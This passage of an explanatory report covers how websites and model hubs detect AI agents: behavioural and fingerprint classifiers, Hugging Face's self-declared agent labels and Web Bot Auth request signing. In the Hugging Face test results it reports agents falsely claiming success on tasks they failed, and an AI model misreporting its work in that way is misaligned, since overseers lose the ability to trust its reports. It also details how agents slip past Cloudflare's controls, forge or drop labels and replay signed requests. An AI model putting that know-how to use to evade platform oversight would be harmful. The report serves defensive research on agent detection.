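The agents in the July intrusion worked mostly through code and exposed tokens, but many agents operate a web browser on a user's behalf. In 2026 several academic groups tested whether a website can recognise these browsing agents during a visit. They built test sites, sent agents and people to them, and trained software to distinguish the agents' recorded visits from the people's.

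This software makes almost no mistakes with agents and tasks like those in its training data. Its scores fall, sometimes to the level of guessing, with a different task, website or harness (the software that gives a model tools and passes on its actions). None of the experiments tested command-line coding agents, the agents a model hub is most likely to meet.

### Typing, scrolling and pointer movement

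FP-Agent, by Wang and two colleagues at the University of California, Davis, has the largest set of human visits. It compared people with seven agents: OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and the agent in its Atlas browser, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and two open-source agents, Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent made 1,000 visits, divided between booking a flight, shopping and replying in a forum. Fifty-six undergraduates made 546 visits, doing the same tasks on their own computers. Every visitor had a separate page with a random address, so the researchers knew who had produced each recording.

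A script on the page recorded 418 features of the browser and computer, such as screen size, fonts and the number of processor cores, and 50 features of behaviour. The researchers then trained a program to identify whether a person or a particular agent had made each visit. Its F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.82 with the browser features alone and 0.999 with behaviour alone.

The browser features did worse mainly because Claude, Browser Use and the Atlas agent looked identical when they ran on the same Mac. All three use a version of Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is based on, and they reported the Mac's own screen and processor.

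The agents behaved differently from people and from one another. Their pointers jumped straight to each target at the moment of the click, while the students' pointers moved continuously. Some agents pasted text or filled a field in one step. Those that typed left less than 10 milliseconds between keys on average. The students typed much more slowly and irregularly, and often pressed one key before releasing the previous one.

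Not all agents have these habits. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents moved the pointer between clicks. A rule based only on jumping pointers would miss these agents.

Wang's team also switched on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots and sent the seven agents to the site again. Cloudflare stopped only Manus, and the other six completed their tasks, whereas FP-Agent detected all seven. Manus is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it identified itself.

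The comparison favours FP-Agent, which was trained on these seven agents on this site. Cloudflare's controls have to work on millions of sites, and one of the two is a switch for blocking AI crawlers. The researchers did not test Cloudflare's paid products or compare how many people each system would wrongly block. Still, the result shows that site owners should not expect the free controls to stop browsing agents.

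### How a classifier is built and scored

*Whose Agent Are You?*, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, describes each step of the process. The researchers studied six agents (AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern, and the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents), 30 people and three conventional web crawlers.

They first collected visits whose source they knew. They gave each agent the same prompt 30 times, telling it to go through seven pages in order and do one short task on each. Each person went through the pages once. One page had a button that appeared only when the pointer was over a panel, and another responded to a click after a delay of 1.5 to 3 seconds. The server logged connections and requests, while a script logged clicks, keys, scrolling and pointer movement.

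The researchers then turned each visit into a row of numbers. Nine described timing, such as the median gap between requests, 36 described the encrypted connection, 35 described the request headers and 108 described behaviour. They removed columns that never varied, filled missing values with the column's median, and converted text, such as operating system names, into numbers.

Next they trained an Extra Trees classifier made up of 200 decision trees. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in a label. A question might be whether the pointer travelled more than 150 pixels. Extra Trees picks the cut-off points at random so the trees make different mistakes, then combines their results.

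To test the classifier, the researchers set aside one visit from each agent, trained the classifier on each agent's other 29 visits, and checked how it labeled the visits they had set aside. They repeated this 30 times, setting aside a different visit from each agent each time.

The F1 score combines precision, the share of visits labelled "Gemini" that came from Gemini, and recall, the share of Gemini's visits that received that label. With precision *P* and recall *R*, F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). Suppose Gemini makes 30 visits, and a classifier labels 40 visits as Gemini, 24 of them correctly. Its precision is 60%, its recall is 80% and its F1 is 0.69. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

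Recall alone can be misleading. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) found that a classifier using one particular feature caught every agent, but only because it labelled every visitor as an agent. In a test with equal numbers of people, bots and agents, its precision was 33% and its macro F1 was 0.17.

In *Whose Agent Are You?*, a classifier using only behaviour got a perfect F1 score, compared with 0.85 for timing, 0.79 for headers and 0.74 for the encrypted connection. The network traits of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT were so similar that classifiers using only headers or only the connection identified no Gemini visits correctly.

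Two details of the set-up probably made a perfect score easier to reach. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the last page in all 30 runs. The behavioural features included which pages a visitor had opened, so the classifier could have separated some agents by whether they finished the list. All 30 people also used a laptop belonging to the researchers, which kept their own network addresses out of the records but meant that a classifier could recognise people by that laptop's traits. When the researchers removed the features most closely tied to a particular machine, the F1 for people fell from 0.97 to 0.84 on connection traits, although the combined score stayed perfect.

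A platform that wants to act during a visit has less evidence. After three requests, the combined classifier in *Whose Agent Are You?* had a macro F1 of just over 0.6. In Wang's experiment, the score stopped improving after about one minute with both kinds of feature, and after about three minutes with behaviour alone. Most of the agents finished their tasks within three minutes. A site that waits for strong behavioural evidence may therefore be too late to prevent a download or a sign-up, though it can still label the account.

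### Recognition from a single page load

In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) used only what a site can learn from one page load, leaving out behaviour. They sent six agents to purpose-built sites: OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, Crawl4AI, Browser Use, ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern. They also sent conventional browser automation tools, and visited the sites themselves for a human comparison. They trained a Random Forest, another classifier made of decision trees, on four-fifths of the 1,370 visits and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times with different random splits.

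| Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Network address | 60% |
| Encrypted connection | 45% |
| Address and connection | 81% |
| Browser traits | 93% |
| All three | 99% |

Agents that run in their maker's cloud were easier to recognise than those on a user's own computer. ChatGPT Agent always reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores, and Wang's team recorded the same values. A local agent shares its owner's network address and often has the same connection traits as an ordinary copy of Chrome. Settings advertised as "stealth" often made an agent easier to detect because they produced inconsistent traits.

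Browser traits worked better in the study by Fayolle and colleagues than in FP-Agent, probably because the two teams tested different agents and recorded different traits. Fayolle and colleagues recorded browser permission settings, such as whether a site may send notifications, and these varied a lot between agents.

Their human comparison is also better controlled in one way than that of *Whose Agent Are You?*. The researchers browsed on the same two Linux machines that ran the local agents, so a detector could not identify those agents by their machine alone. But two machines represent little of the range of computers that real visitors use. Browser traits identified Claude for Chrome almost perfectly, which is surprising because it works inside the user's own browser. That result may depend on incidental settings on those machines.

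If the result holds on a wider range of computers, this method would suit a hub's sign-up page better than one that needs minutes of behaviour, because it gives an answer before the visitor has typed anything.

### Identifying the model or the tool

A platform might also want to know which AI model is making an agent's decisions. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, ran 14 models through the same harness, Midscene.js, so that differences in behaviour would come from the models. These included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, two Gemini models and several open-weight models. They answered questions using Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon, with two sets of tasks on each site. The study had no human comparison group because the researchers assumed that the site already knew its visitor was an agent.

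A script recorded events on each page, from which the researchers calculated 41 features. These included the pause before the first action, how widely the clicks were spread and how far the agent scrolled. The researchers used the features to train XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of earlier ones. Its macro F1 was between 0.73 and 0.79 on the four sets of tasks, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. It scored 0.97 on one set for the easiest model to recognise, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, and 0.45 on another for the hardest, GLM-4.6V-Flash.

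Timing was the most useful evidence, especially how long a model paused and how much its pauses varied. More capable models were no easier or harder to recognise. Recognising a model took a fairly long visit, as the average score was 0.27 after ten events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100.

The researchers then ran six of the models through a second harness, Browser Use. A classifier trained on one harness and tested on the other scored between 0.10 and 0.21, compared with about 0.17 for guessing. Training on both harnesses brought the score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. The classifier had therefore learned how each model behaves in a particular harness.

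Telling an agent from a person depends even more on the tool that controls the browser. Choudhary and colleagues recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled Chrome through Playwright, a common tool for operating a browser from a program. They designed some of their classifier's features to detect the pauses while a model decides what to do, but the classifier did just as well without them. It recognised agents because Playwright does not produce the stream of small events that a physical mouse does. Two features, the rate of pointer events and the variation in how long clicks last, were enough to find every agent in the test without mistaking a person or bot for one.

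That study has a weaker comparison group because its human recordings came from people solving CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from programs) and its bots were simulated. To check whether the difference in tasks explained the result, the researchers removed typing and scrolling features, and the classifier still found every agent.

The main limitation for a platform is that recognising the model or the tool doesn't identify the operator, since anyone can run Browser Use with a commercially available model. Recognising ChatGPT Agent is more informative because it runs on OpenAI's own systems, so the platform at least knows which company to contact.

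### New tasks, new versions and new agents

All these classifiers choose from a fixed list of labels, and they score best on tests that closely resemble their training data. Two of the studies measured how performance changes under different conditions.

| What was new in the test | Study | F1 in familiar conditions | F1 after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task, using behaviour only | Wang | Over 0.99 | 0.63–0.80 |
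| Task, using behaviour and browser traits | Wang | 1.00 | 0.93–0.97 |
| Task on the same website | Lugoloobi and colleagues | 0.73–0.79 | 0.41–0.56 |
| Website | Lugoloobi and colleagues | 0.71–0.81 | 0.26–0.30 |
| Harness | Lugoloobi and colleagues | 0.80–0.83 | 0.10–0.21 |

Classifiers trained on behaviour transfer badly because behaviour depends partly on the page. Booking a flight involves date pickers and many short fields, while a forum reply is one long text. A hub could not expect a classifier trained on a shop to work on a page for uploading datasets. In Lugoloobi's experiment, combining traces from several tasks on one site restored good scores, so a platform would have to collect its own data.

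An agent missing from the training data is a more serious problem. Choudhary and colleagues trained four classifiers to tell people from conventional bots, then tested them on the Claude sessions. Three each labelled between 30% and 39% of the sessions as human. The fourth classified every session as a bot, but it relied on signs such as missing scroll events, which the researchers consider brittle. When they added "agent" as a third category and retrained the classifiers, the problem disappeared, at least for the kind of agent they had added.

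A classifier can also be designed to answer "unknown". Lugoloobi and colleagues left each of their 14 models out of the training data in turn and tested how well the classifier could tell that model's visits from those of the models it knew. They measured this by AUROC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Most models scored above 0.6. GPT-5.4 reached 0.84 on one set of tasks, but Seed-2.0-Lite scored 0.38 on another, worse than guessing, although it was the easiest model to recognise when the classifier had trained on it. A platform could use an "unknown" result to decide which visits to study further, but the result is much too unreliable to justify blocking anyone.

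Detection is largely untested on new versions of familiar agents. *Whose Agent Are You?* did not test its classifier on later releases, and its researchers expect it to perform worse as agents change. Wang's team saw ChatGPT Agent's browser traits change during the study.

A large platform could feasibly keep a classifier current. Lugoloobi's took about three seconds to train on all 14 models, though collecting the recordings took about three days and $2,890 in model fees. The platform would have to repeat some of that work whenever an important agent or one of the platform's pages changed.

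The studies also provide little evidence of how often these classifiers would mistake a person for an agent. The strictest test is in *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026), which trained four classifiers on eight people and tested them on four others doing a shopping task that was not in the training data. All four classifiers labelled all 24 human visits correctly. They only confused agents and conventional bots with each other, and their average accuracy was 95.8%.

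But 24 visits without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 12%. For the 30 people in *Whose Agent Are You?* the limit is about 10%. Both are 95% confidence limits that assume independent visits, but repeat visits by the same four people are not independent. To show that a classifier meets the one-in-a-thousand rate from the earlier base-rate example, researchers would need about 3,000 error-free visits by people with varied computers and habits, far more than any experiment here recorded.

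### Agents that use no browser

A hub loses most of the evidence that worked in these experiments when it has no script running in a page. Xu and Li list the evidence each kind of interface provides, and for API clients and command-line tools they list only the web requests themselves.

Like the requests from coding agents that appeared as "axios" or "curl", these requests are better evidence of what software sent them than of whether an agent was using it. Xu and Li found that bots and agents using the same tool had identical connection and header fingerprints.

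Timing is more promising, because a model needs time to choose its next action whether or not it uses a browser. In Xu and Li's experiment, the median gap between requests was 3.2 seconds for agents, 0.6 seconds for people and 0.4 seconds for bots. They still consider timing unreliable because it is easy to change. It also becomes useful only after many requests. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, timing alone scored around 0.3 early in a visit. In Borysenko's test, Claude Code sent a single request per prompt, which left no gap to measure. If an agent writes a script to download a hundred files, the gaps between downloads reflect the speed of the script rather than the model.

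In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) recognised agents without using a page script. They studied the encrypted traffic between users and 50 specialised AI agents, such as research and coding assistants, and identified the agent from the size and timing of the data alone, with an F1 of 0.87. A web search followed by a summary produces a different pattern of traffic from generating an image.

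A model hub could not copy this method directly, because traffic between a user and an agent does not pass through it. But a compute host carries the traffic when an agent on its machines calls a model elsewhere, and it might find similar patterns there. Zhang and colleagues did not test that arrangement, and many ordinary applications on such hosts also call AI models.

Processes on the machine rarely reveal an agent. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) examines how companies can find unapproved agents on employees' computers, which are much like rented development machines. Agents on these computers edit files, install packages, run tests and open encrypted connections, just as developers do. They often run inside legitimate programs such as a code editor. A working agent can also be a few dozen lines of Python that run for a few seconds, with nothing to install.

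Xu and Li also tried asking the client to prove that it was a language model. Their server generates a report of about 800 words from a private template, along with a question about it. Eight models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, while two rule-based scripts answered 21% and 4% correctly. The models used about 1,650 tokens per answer on average (a token is a word or part of a word), and their median response times ranged from 1.4 to 6.1 seconds. The test doesn't require a mouse or a web page, so it would work over an API.

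This is the reverse of a CAPTCHA, since it aims to admit agents and keep out simpler programs. That makes sense for a service built for agents, but it would be harmful on a model hub, where the simpler programs are mostly legitimate build systems and training jobs. A correct answer also shows only that a model took part at that moment, not who runs the agent or what it will do next.

Behavioural classifiers are therefore of limited use on these platforms, though they could help at a sign-up form or in a notebook that someone edits in a browser.

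### Costs to privacy and accessibility

Recordings of typing and pointer movements that reveal an agent can also identify a person. *Whose Agent Are You?* cites research by Crichton and colleagues on 150,000 users, in which people lost 78–85% of their anonymity within the first minute of a new browsing session. A platform that records every visitor to find a few agents collects similar data about everyone else.

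Records of which agents people use are sensitive too. Zhang and colleagues tried to infer the occupations of 49 people from the agents they preferred. They divided occupations into 12 groups, and the right group was among their top three guesses for 69% of the participants, compared with 25% for random guesses. Using a medical agent might similarly suggest an illness.

Lugoloobi and colleagues are more concerned about the safety of the agent's user. A malicious site that knows which model is visiting can choose an attack that works on that model, or show it false information that other visitors never see. Because the site only observes, the user has no sign that the site has identified the model. A platform that stores the identity of visiting models should therefore protect it.

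The researchers took precautions that a commercial platform might not. Participants in Wang's study agreed to the recording and could stop at any time. The site scrambled their network addresses before storing them and did not run the scripts that collected identifying details.

A platform could limit the harm by collecting less data. Choudhary and colleagues needed only two features to find the agents in their test. The browser could calculate both without sending the platform a full record of pointer movements or keystrokes. Two features worked less well for separating people from conventional bots, so a platform that wants to detect both agents and bots would need a few more.

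People who use assistive software may be harmed most by detection, because several of the strongest signs of an agent are normal for them. Many blind people navigate with a keyboard and a screen reader, so they may produce no pointer movement. Dictation software can insert a whole phrase at once, as an agent does when it pastes. Screen readers rely on the accessibility tree, a description of a page's buttons, links and fields that AutoGen also uses to navigate.

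None of the experiments was designed to measure this. Their human participants were students, volunteers and the researchers, and no study recruited people because they used assistive software. Fayolle and colleagues note that earlier research raised privacy and accessibility concerns about behaviour-based CAPTCHAs.

An average error rate can hide errors concentrated in a small group. Suppose one visitor in 200 uses software that makes their behaviour look automated, and a classifier wrongly flags all of them. The overall false-positive rate rises by only half a percentage point, but all of those people face a challenge or a refusal on every visit. If the second test were a visual puzzle, many of them would fail that too.

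Platforms should test a classifier with users of assistive software before it affects anyone's access. They shouldn't block a visitor just because mouse movement is missing. A login or an emailed code would be a better second check, since neither depends on how a person moves a pointer.

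## Agent labels on the Hugging Face Hub

A model hub can observe little of the behaviour that identifies browsing agents, but agents often reach it through software the hub supplies, and that software can label their requests. Since 3 April 2026, Hugging Face's official Python library, huggingface_hub, has checked whether a coding agent is running it and, if so, added the name of the agent's harness to each request. The company's command-line tool, hf, is built on the same library.

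### How a request gets its label

Coding agents set environment variables, which are named values that a program passes to any program it starts. Claude Code sets CLAUDECODE, for example, and Codex sets CODEX_SANDBOX. According to Hugging Face's *Designing the hf CLI as an agent-optimized way to work* (2026), the library reads these variables on the user's machine and adds a label to the user-agent string. A package from Vercel, a web-hosting company, inspired the method.

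Suppose Claude Code runs a script that loads a model with Transformers, another Hugging Face library. The script's request for the model's settings would look roughly like this, with made-up version numbers and the access token hidden:

```
GET /Qwen/Qwen3-0.6B/resolve/main/config.json HTTP/1.1
Host: huggingface.co
User-Agent: transformers/5.0.0; hf_hub/1.9.0; python/3.12.3; torch/2.10.0; agent/claude-code
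Authorization: Bearer hf_***
```

The user-agent string lists the software involved and ends with the label. Hugging Face's code omits the label if the user has turned off telemetry, the automatic reporting of usage data.

Programs inherit environment variables, so the label also covers scripts that an agent starts, even though their timing would not reveal the agent. A job that the agent submits to another machine would normally start with fresh variables and have no label.

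### The registry of harnesses

Hugging Face keeps a public registry of harnesses and the variables that identify them. The entry for Codex lists three variables, any one of which is enough to identify it. A developer adds a harness by proposing a change to a public file. In return, the Hub credits activity to the tool by name, links to its website and includes it in leaderboards, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*.

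At first the list was part of the library, so the library couldn't recognise a new harness until users updated it. A later version of the detection code (Hugging Face, 2026) downloads the list from the Hub at most once a day. If the download fails and the machine has no saved copy, the request goes out without a label. This prevents a failure in usage counting from interrupting anyone's work, but it also makes a missing label poor evidence that a person typed the command.

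A harness can also identify itself by setting either of two general variables, AI_AGENT or AGENT. If the library doesn't recognise the name, it sends the label "unknown". An unregistered harness that sets neither variable gets no label, so it is missing from the counts.

### First counts and monthly shares

Hugging Face published its first counts on 4 June 2026. Claude Code had 39,500 users and 48.6 million requests, and Codex had 34,800 users and 36.4 million requests. All other harnesses had far fewer users and requests.

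The company also publishes a dataset of each harness's share of labelled traffic. The largest shares for the first three months were:

| Harness | Requests, April | Requests, May | Requests, June | Users, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67.8% | 6.4% | 23.9% | 25.4% |
| Codex | 10.4% | 14.1% | 19.8% | 18.5% |
| Cursor's command-line agent | 9.0% | 15.4% | 10.2% | 6.3% |
| Antigravity (Google) | 3.1% | 1.7% | 2.7% | 6.4% |
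| OpenClaw | 2.8% | 1.1% | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| Unknown | 4.5% | 59.8% | 37.7% | 35.2% |

In July, Claude Code made 44.4% of the requests and unknown harnesses made nearly a quarter, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarises a report by the company.

The dataset contains no user totals, but they can be estimated from its smallest percentages, because each must represent a whole number of users. In April, opencode had 0.0017% of users and Augment's command-line agent had 0.0083%, which fits one user and five users out of about 60,000. The same method gives about 121,000 users in May and 174,000 in June, counting a person once for each harness they used. Because the total is growing so fast, a harness can lose share while gaining users, as Hugging Face warns.

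By these estimates, Codex's shares work out at about 9,600 users in April and 25,200 in May, which add up to the 34,800 that Hugging Face reported. Claude Code's monthly figures also add up to its reported total. Hugging Face describes these totals as distinct users, but it probably counted anyone active in both months twice. If so, the averages are about 1,230 requests a month per Claude Code user and 1,050 per Codex user, or around 40 a day.

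### Comparing requests with users

Dividing a harness's share of requests by its share of users gives the number of requests its average user makes relative to the average labelled user. In Hugging Face's example, an agent has 30% of requests but 8% of users, a ratio of almost four, which the company interprets as "a small crowd running heavy automated pipelines". A ratio well below one means many people each make few requests.

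In June the ratio was 2.5 for OpenClaw, 1.6 for Cursor's command-line agent and 0.4 for Antigravity, so the average OpenClaw user sent about six times as many requests as the average Antigravity user. But OpenClaw's ratio was 0.9 in April and 0.6 in May, and a few very busy accounts among its roughly 1,600 June users could explain the jump. The ratio for Cursor's command-line agent was above one in all three months, which is better evidence of regular automated work.

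A platform could use the ratio to decide which harness developers to contact first about wasteful traffic, because one fix to a heavily used harness could remove a lot of that traffic. Heavy use is not in itself a sign of abuse, though, and the ratio doesn't measure the load on the Hub's machines, since a request for a settings file counts the same as one for a model of many gigabytes.

### Why "unknown" jumped in May

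The share of requests labeled unknown rose from 4.5% in April to 59.8% in May, then fell to 37.7% in June. Hugging Face does not explain these changes. It advises against comparing April with later months because harnesses added detection at different times during the rollout.

Between April and May, Claude Code's share of users fell from 54.1% to 5.8%, while the unknown share rose from 6.2% to 54.3%. Together they made up about 60% of users in each of the three months. The library most likely stopped recognising much of Claude Code's traffic. The alternative, that most Claude Code users left and an almost equal share arrived with unregistered tools, would be quite a coincidence.

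An early version of the library had a flaw that would produce this pattern. It checked AI_AGENT before any harness's own variables, and labelled the client "unknown" unless the value exactly matched a name on its list (Hugging Face, 2026). Claude Code sets AI_AGENT to a value such as "claude-code_2-1-201_agent", according to the documentation of *is-ai-agent*, a separate detection library. The version number would have prevented a match, so the library would have labelled Claude Code "unknown" even though CLAUDECODE was also set.

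The later version of Hugging Face's code checks each harness's own variables first, so it would recognise Claude Code. Traffic from users who updated the library would have moved from "unknown" back to Claude Code, which fits the figures for June and July. This explanation still lacks the date when Claude Code began to set AI_AGENT this way. Some of the unknown traffic surely also came from harnesses that were not yet registered.

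A labelling fault explains Claude Code's swings better than The AI Wire's interpretation, "a market with no incumbent". It would also mean that the first counts understate Claude Code's use, since they leave out whatever the library labelled "unknown" in May. Treating unknown agents as suspicious is therefore risky. A hub that had throttled them in May would probably have slowed mostly users of Claude Code, one of the best-known coding agents.

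### Wrong and missing labels

Agents declare the label themselves, and the Hub cannot check it. Any program can set the variables or write its own user-agent string. An agent with a stolen token, like those in the July intrusion, has no reason to send an accurate label. The documentation of *agenthint*, a similar detection tool, describes its results as advisory and rules out using them for authentication or policy enforcement. A platform that needs proof has to require something harder to copy, such as the signed requests in the next section.

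Labels can also be wrong when nobody intends to deceive. Amp, another coding agent, sets CLAUDECODE for compatibility, and CodeBuddy copies several of Claude Code's variables. *is-ai-agent* checks for both agents before it checks for Claude Code. Hugging Face's figures through June didn't list either agent separately, so the library may have counted some of their users under Claude Code.

Some users labelled as agents may be people. Older versions of Cursor set the variable CURSOR_TRACE_ID in the editor's terminal whether a person or the agent was typing, so *is-ai-agent* requires a second sign before it reports an agent. Hugging Face's code needs only that variable. The registry likewise recognises Warp, a terminal program with a built-in agent, by a variable that names the terminal. Warp had 0.75% of labelled users in June but only 0.12% of requests, which would fit with many of them being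 people who type an occasional command.

The dataset also misses agents that don't use the Python library. An agent can call the Hub's API directly with a tool such as curl, or download a page as the coding agents in Borysenko's test did. Hugging Face's *Agents on the Hub* describes a JavaScript client for agents, which the dataset doesn't count either. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, has written that most of the company's usage now comes from agents. Readers can't confirm this from the published shares, which compare agents only with one another.

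Even a correct label identifies only the harness, not the operator. Codex gets the same label whether a student runs one copy or a company runs a thousand.

Hugging Face's library does not currently send a session identifier as part of the agent label. Claude Code and several other harnesses give one to the programs they start, and *is-ai-agent* can read it. Sending it would let the Hub link all the requests from one run and pause a single runaway agent without blocking its owner's other work. But the identifier would be no harder to fake than the label, and it would let the Hub follow a user's activity more closely.

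### What honest operators gain

The check that produces the label also changes what the hf tool prints. A person who lists models sees a coloured table with long names cut to fit the screen. An agent gets tab-separated text with every name and date in full, so it doesn't need a second request to get the complete names.

The tool also tries to keep agents from getting stuck. It asks a person to confirm before deleting a repository, but an agent can't answer the prompt, so for agents the command stops immediately with an error that names the option for skipping confirmation. Many commands end by suggesting the next one, with the relevant identifiers filled in. Agents often repeat a command after a timeout, and Hugging Face designed operations such as uploads to be safe to repeat.

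Hugging Face tested the tool on 18 tasks, such as copying files between repositories or creating a repository with a branch and a tag. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted nearly every task ten times with each set of tools. The researchers then checked on the live Hub whether each task was done, because agents sometimes report success when they have failed.

| Agent | Tool | Success score | Tokens compared with hf | False reports of success |
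|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | hf | 0.94 | – | 2 of 163 |
| Claude Code | curl or Python library | 0.84 | 1.3–1.6 times | 11 of 163 |
| Codex | hf | 0.93 | – | 3 of 163 |
| Codex | curl or Python library | 0.92 | 1.6–1.8 times | 10 of 163 |

The savings came from tasks with several steps. Codex used six times as many tokens without hf to create, synchronise and prune a storage area. For simple lookups, hf sometimes used more tokens. Counting a dataset's rows, for example, took more than three times as many tokens with it. Loading Hugging Face's short command reference for agents in advance cut the average number of commands per task from about ten to seven.

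Hugging Face was testing its own product, using models that newer ones have since overtaken. The test also compared hf with other tools rather than agent output with human output, so it doesn't show how much of the saving came from recognising the agent. Better commands alone might account for most of it.

A platform benefits when agents make fewer failed calls, and the labels help it find out why calls fail. If one harness starts repeating the same request, staff can contact its developer instead of thousands of users. Labelled traffic also gives the platform examples of how cooperative agents behave, which it would need to train a classifier for its own service.

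All of this depends on users leaving the label on. They can get most of the benefit without identifying their harness by requesting the agent output with a command option and turning telemetry off. Labelling is automatic and currently has no drawback for them. If the Hub gave labelled agents a lower rate limit than unlabelled scripts, many operators would have a good reason to remove the label, and those who left it on would be slowed down for identifying themselves.

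## Signed agent requests under Web Bot Auth

Any program can copy an agent's self-reported label on the Hugging Face Hub. Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that lets a site check who sent a request. The agent signs each request with a secret key, and the site checks the signature against a public key on the agent operator's website. Cloudflare proposed the scheme in May 2025. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is now developing it.

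### Address lists and reverse lookups

Minutes of a July 2025 meeting (IETF, 2025) list three usual ways to recognise a bot. One is the user-agent string, which anyone can copy. The other two check the bot's network address, either against a list published by its operator or through a reverse lookup.

In a reverse lookup, the site uses the internet's naming system to find the name listed for the visitor's address. If the name ends in a search engine's domain, for example, the site then looks up that name and checks that it leads back to the same address. The second step is necessary because whoever controls an address can give it a misleading name.

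These methods suit a search engine that runs its crawler on its own machines, but they work badly for an agent on a rented machine. The cloud provider owns the address and includes it in its published list. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) points out that even if the agent's operator publishes the address too, little ties it to that operator. A reverse lookup will often return only the cloud provider's name. Several companies' agents may also share an address, and the provider may later assign it to another customer.

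An operator can buy its own block of IP addresses, but Meunier and Major describe this as expensive and slow, and the block may come with a bad reputation from earlier use. Buying addresses doesn't help with an agent running on a user's laptop, because its requests come from the user's address.

An operator could instead agree on a secret with each site, but that is impractical across the whole web. Model hubs already do something similar by issuing access tokens, though a token identifies an account rather than the operator of the agent using it.

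### Signing and checking a request

Web Bot Auth uses a pair of keys. The operator signs requests with a private key, which it keeps secret, and the site checks the signatures with a public key, which can't make them. The signing method comes from HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), a finished standard that lets a sender sign chosen parts of a web request. Web Bot Auth adds rules about what to sign and where the site can find the public key.

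The operator first publishes its public keys in a file called a key directory, at a fixed location on its website. Suppose an operator at agents.example then sends an agent to fetch a model's settings from a hub at hub.example, at noon UTC on 1 December 2026. The request would look like this, with the long values shortened and one header split over three lines:

```
GET /models/small-1/config.json HTTP/1.1
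Host: hub.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agents.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1")
  ;created=1796126400;expires=1796126460
  ;keyid="poqkLGiy...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:jdq0SqOw...:
```

Signature-Agent gives the location of the keys. Signature-Input lists what the agent signed, here the hub's hostname ("@authority") and the Signature-Agent entry. The two times are in seconds since the start of 1970 and make the signature valid for one minute. The keyid is a short value calculated from the public key, which the hub uses to find the right key in the directory. The tag marks this as a Web Bot Auth signature.

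The agent doesn't sign the request as a whole. It assembles the chosen parts into a short text and signs that:

```
"@authority": hub.example
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://agents.example"
"@signature-params": ("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1")
  ;created=1796126400;expires=1796126460
  ;keyid="poqkLGiy...";tag="web-bot-auth"
```

The hub builds the same text from the request it received. If it has no key for this operator, it fetches the directory from agents.example and picks the key that matches the keyid. It then checks that the signature is valid for the text and has not expired. The hub saves the key for later requests.

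The hub has to save the key together with the address it came from. Otherwise, an operator could sign with its own key while naming another company in Signature-Agent, and the hub would attribute the request to that company. Meunier and Major require this because the impersonated company would have no way to notice.

The hub also fetches a file from an address that a stranger chose, so Meunier and Major recommend a size limit, a time limit and a ban on fetching from addresses inside the site's own network.

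### Copied and altered requests

The signature in the example covers the hostname but not the file the agent asked for. Someone who obtained a copy of the signed request could therefore change much of it before the minute was up. Meunier and Major recommend also signing the path, which identifies the file, and the method, which specifies whether the request is a download, an upload or a deletion.

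| Change to the request | Signature covers hostname and Signature-Agent | Signature also covers method and path |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to a different site | Fails | Fails |
| Names a different operator | Fails | Fails |
| Asks for a different file | Passes | Fails |
| Becomes a deletion instead of a download | Passes | Fails |
| Carries different uploaded content | Passes | Passes |
| None, sent again within the minute | Passes | Passes |
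| None, sent again after the minute | Fails | Fails |

To protect an upload, the agent has to add a Content-Digest header, which contains a hash of the content, and sign that header too. The draft makes this optional because most automated requests are downloads, and because an agent would have to hold the whole upload before sending it. A hub should probably require it for signed uploads, since a dataset's content is what makes it dangerous.

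An exact copy of a signed request is harder to stop. The agent can include a nonce, a random value meant for a single use, and the site can refuse any request that repeats one. All of the site's servers must then share one record of used nonces. A hub that receives 1,000 signed requests a second would have to store about 60,000 nonces if signatures last a minute, but 86 million if they last 24 hours, the longest lifetime the draft recommends.

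Cloudflare does not check nonces, according to *Web Bot Auth*, its instructions for operators. It relies on short signature lifetimes and suggests that a minute is often enough. This seems reasonable for downloads, because encryption hides the signed headers from anyone watching the network. A thief would have to copy them from a proxy, a log or the agent's own machine and use them almost immediately. For deletions and changes to account settings, a hub could require a fresh nonce and check it.

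### Stolen keys and failed fetches

If someone steals the private key, the operator can remove the matching public key from its directory but can't alert the sites that saved a copy. Those sites will keep accepting requests signed with the stolen key until they next refresh. The draft's sample directory allows sites to save it for 24 hours, so a thief could keep using the key for most of a day.

A site might also fail to reach the directory. Meunier and Major forbid sites from discarding a saved key when this happens, since an outage at one operator would otherwise invalidate that operator's signatures everywhere. If the site has no saved key, it should record the request as "unverified" rather than "invalid", because the signature may be genuine and the operator's web server may be down.

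### The standard at the end of 2026

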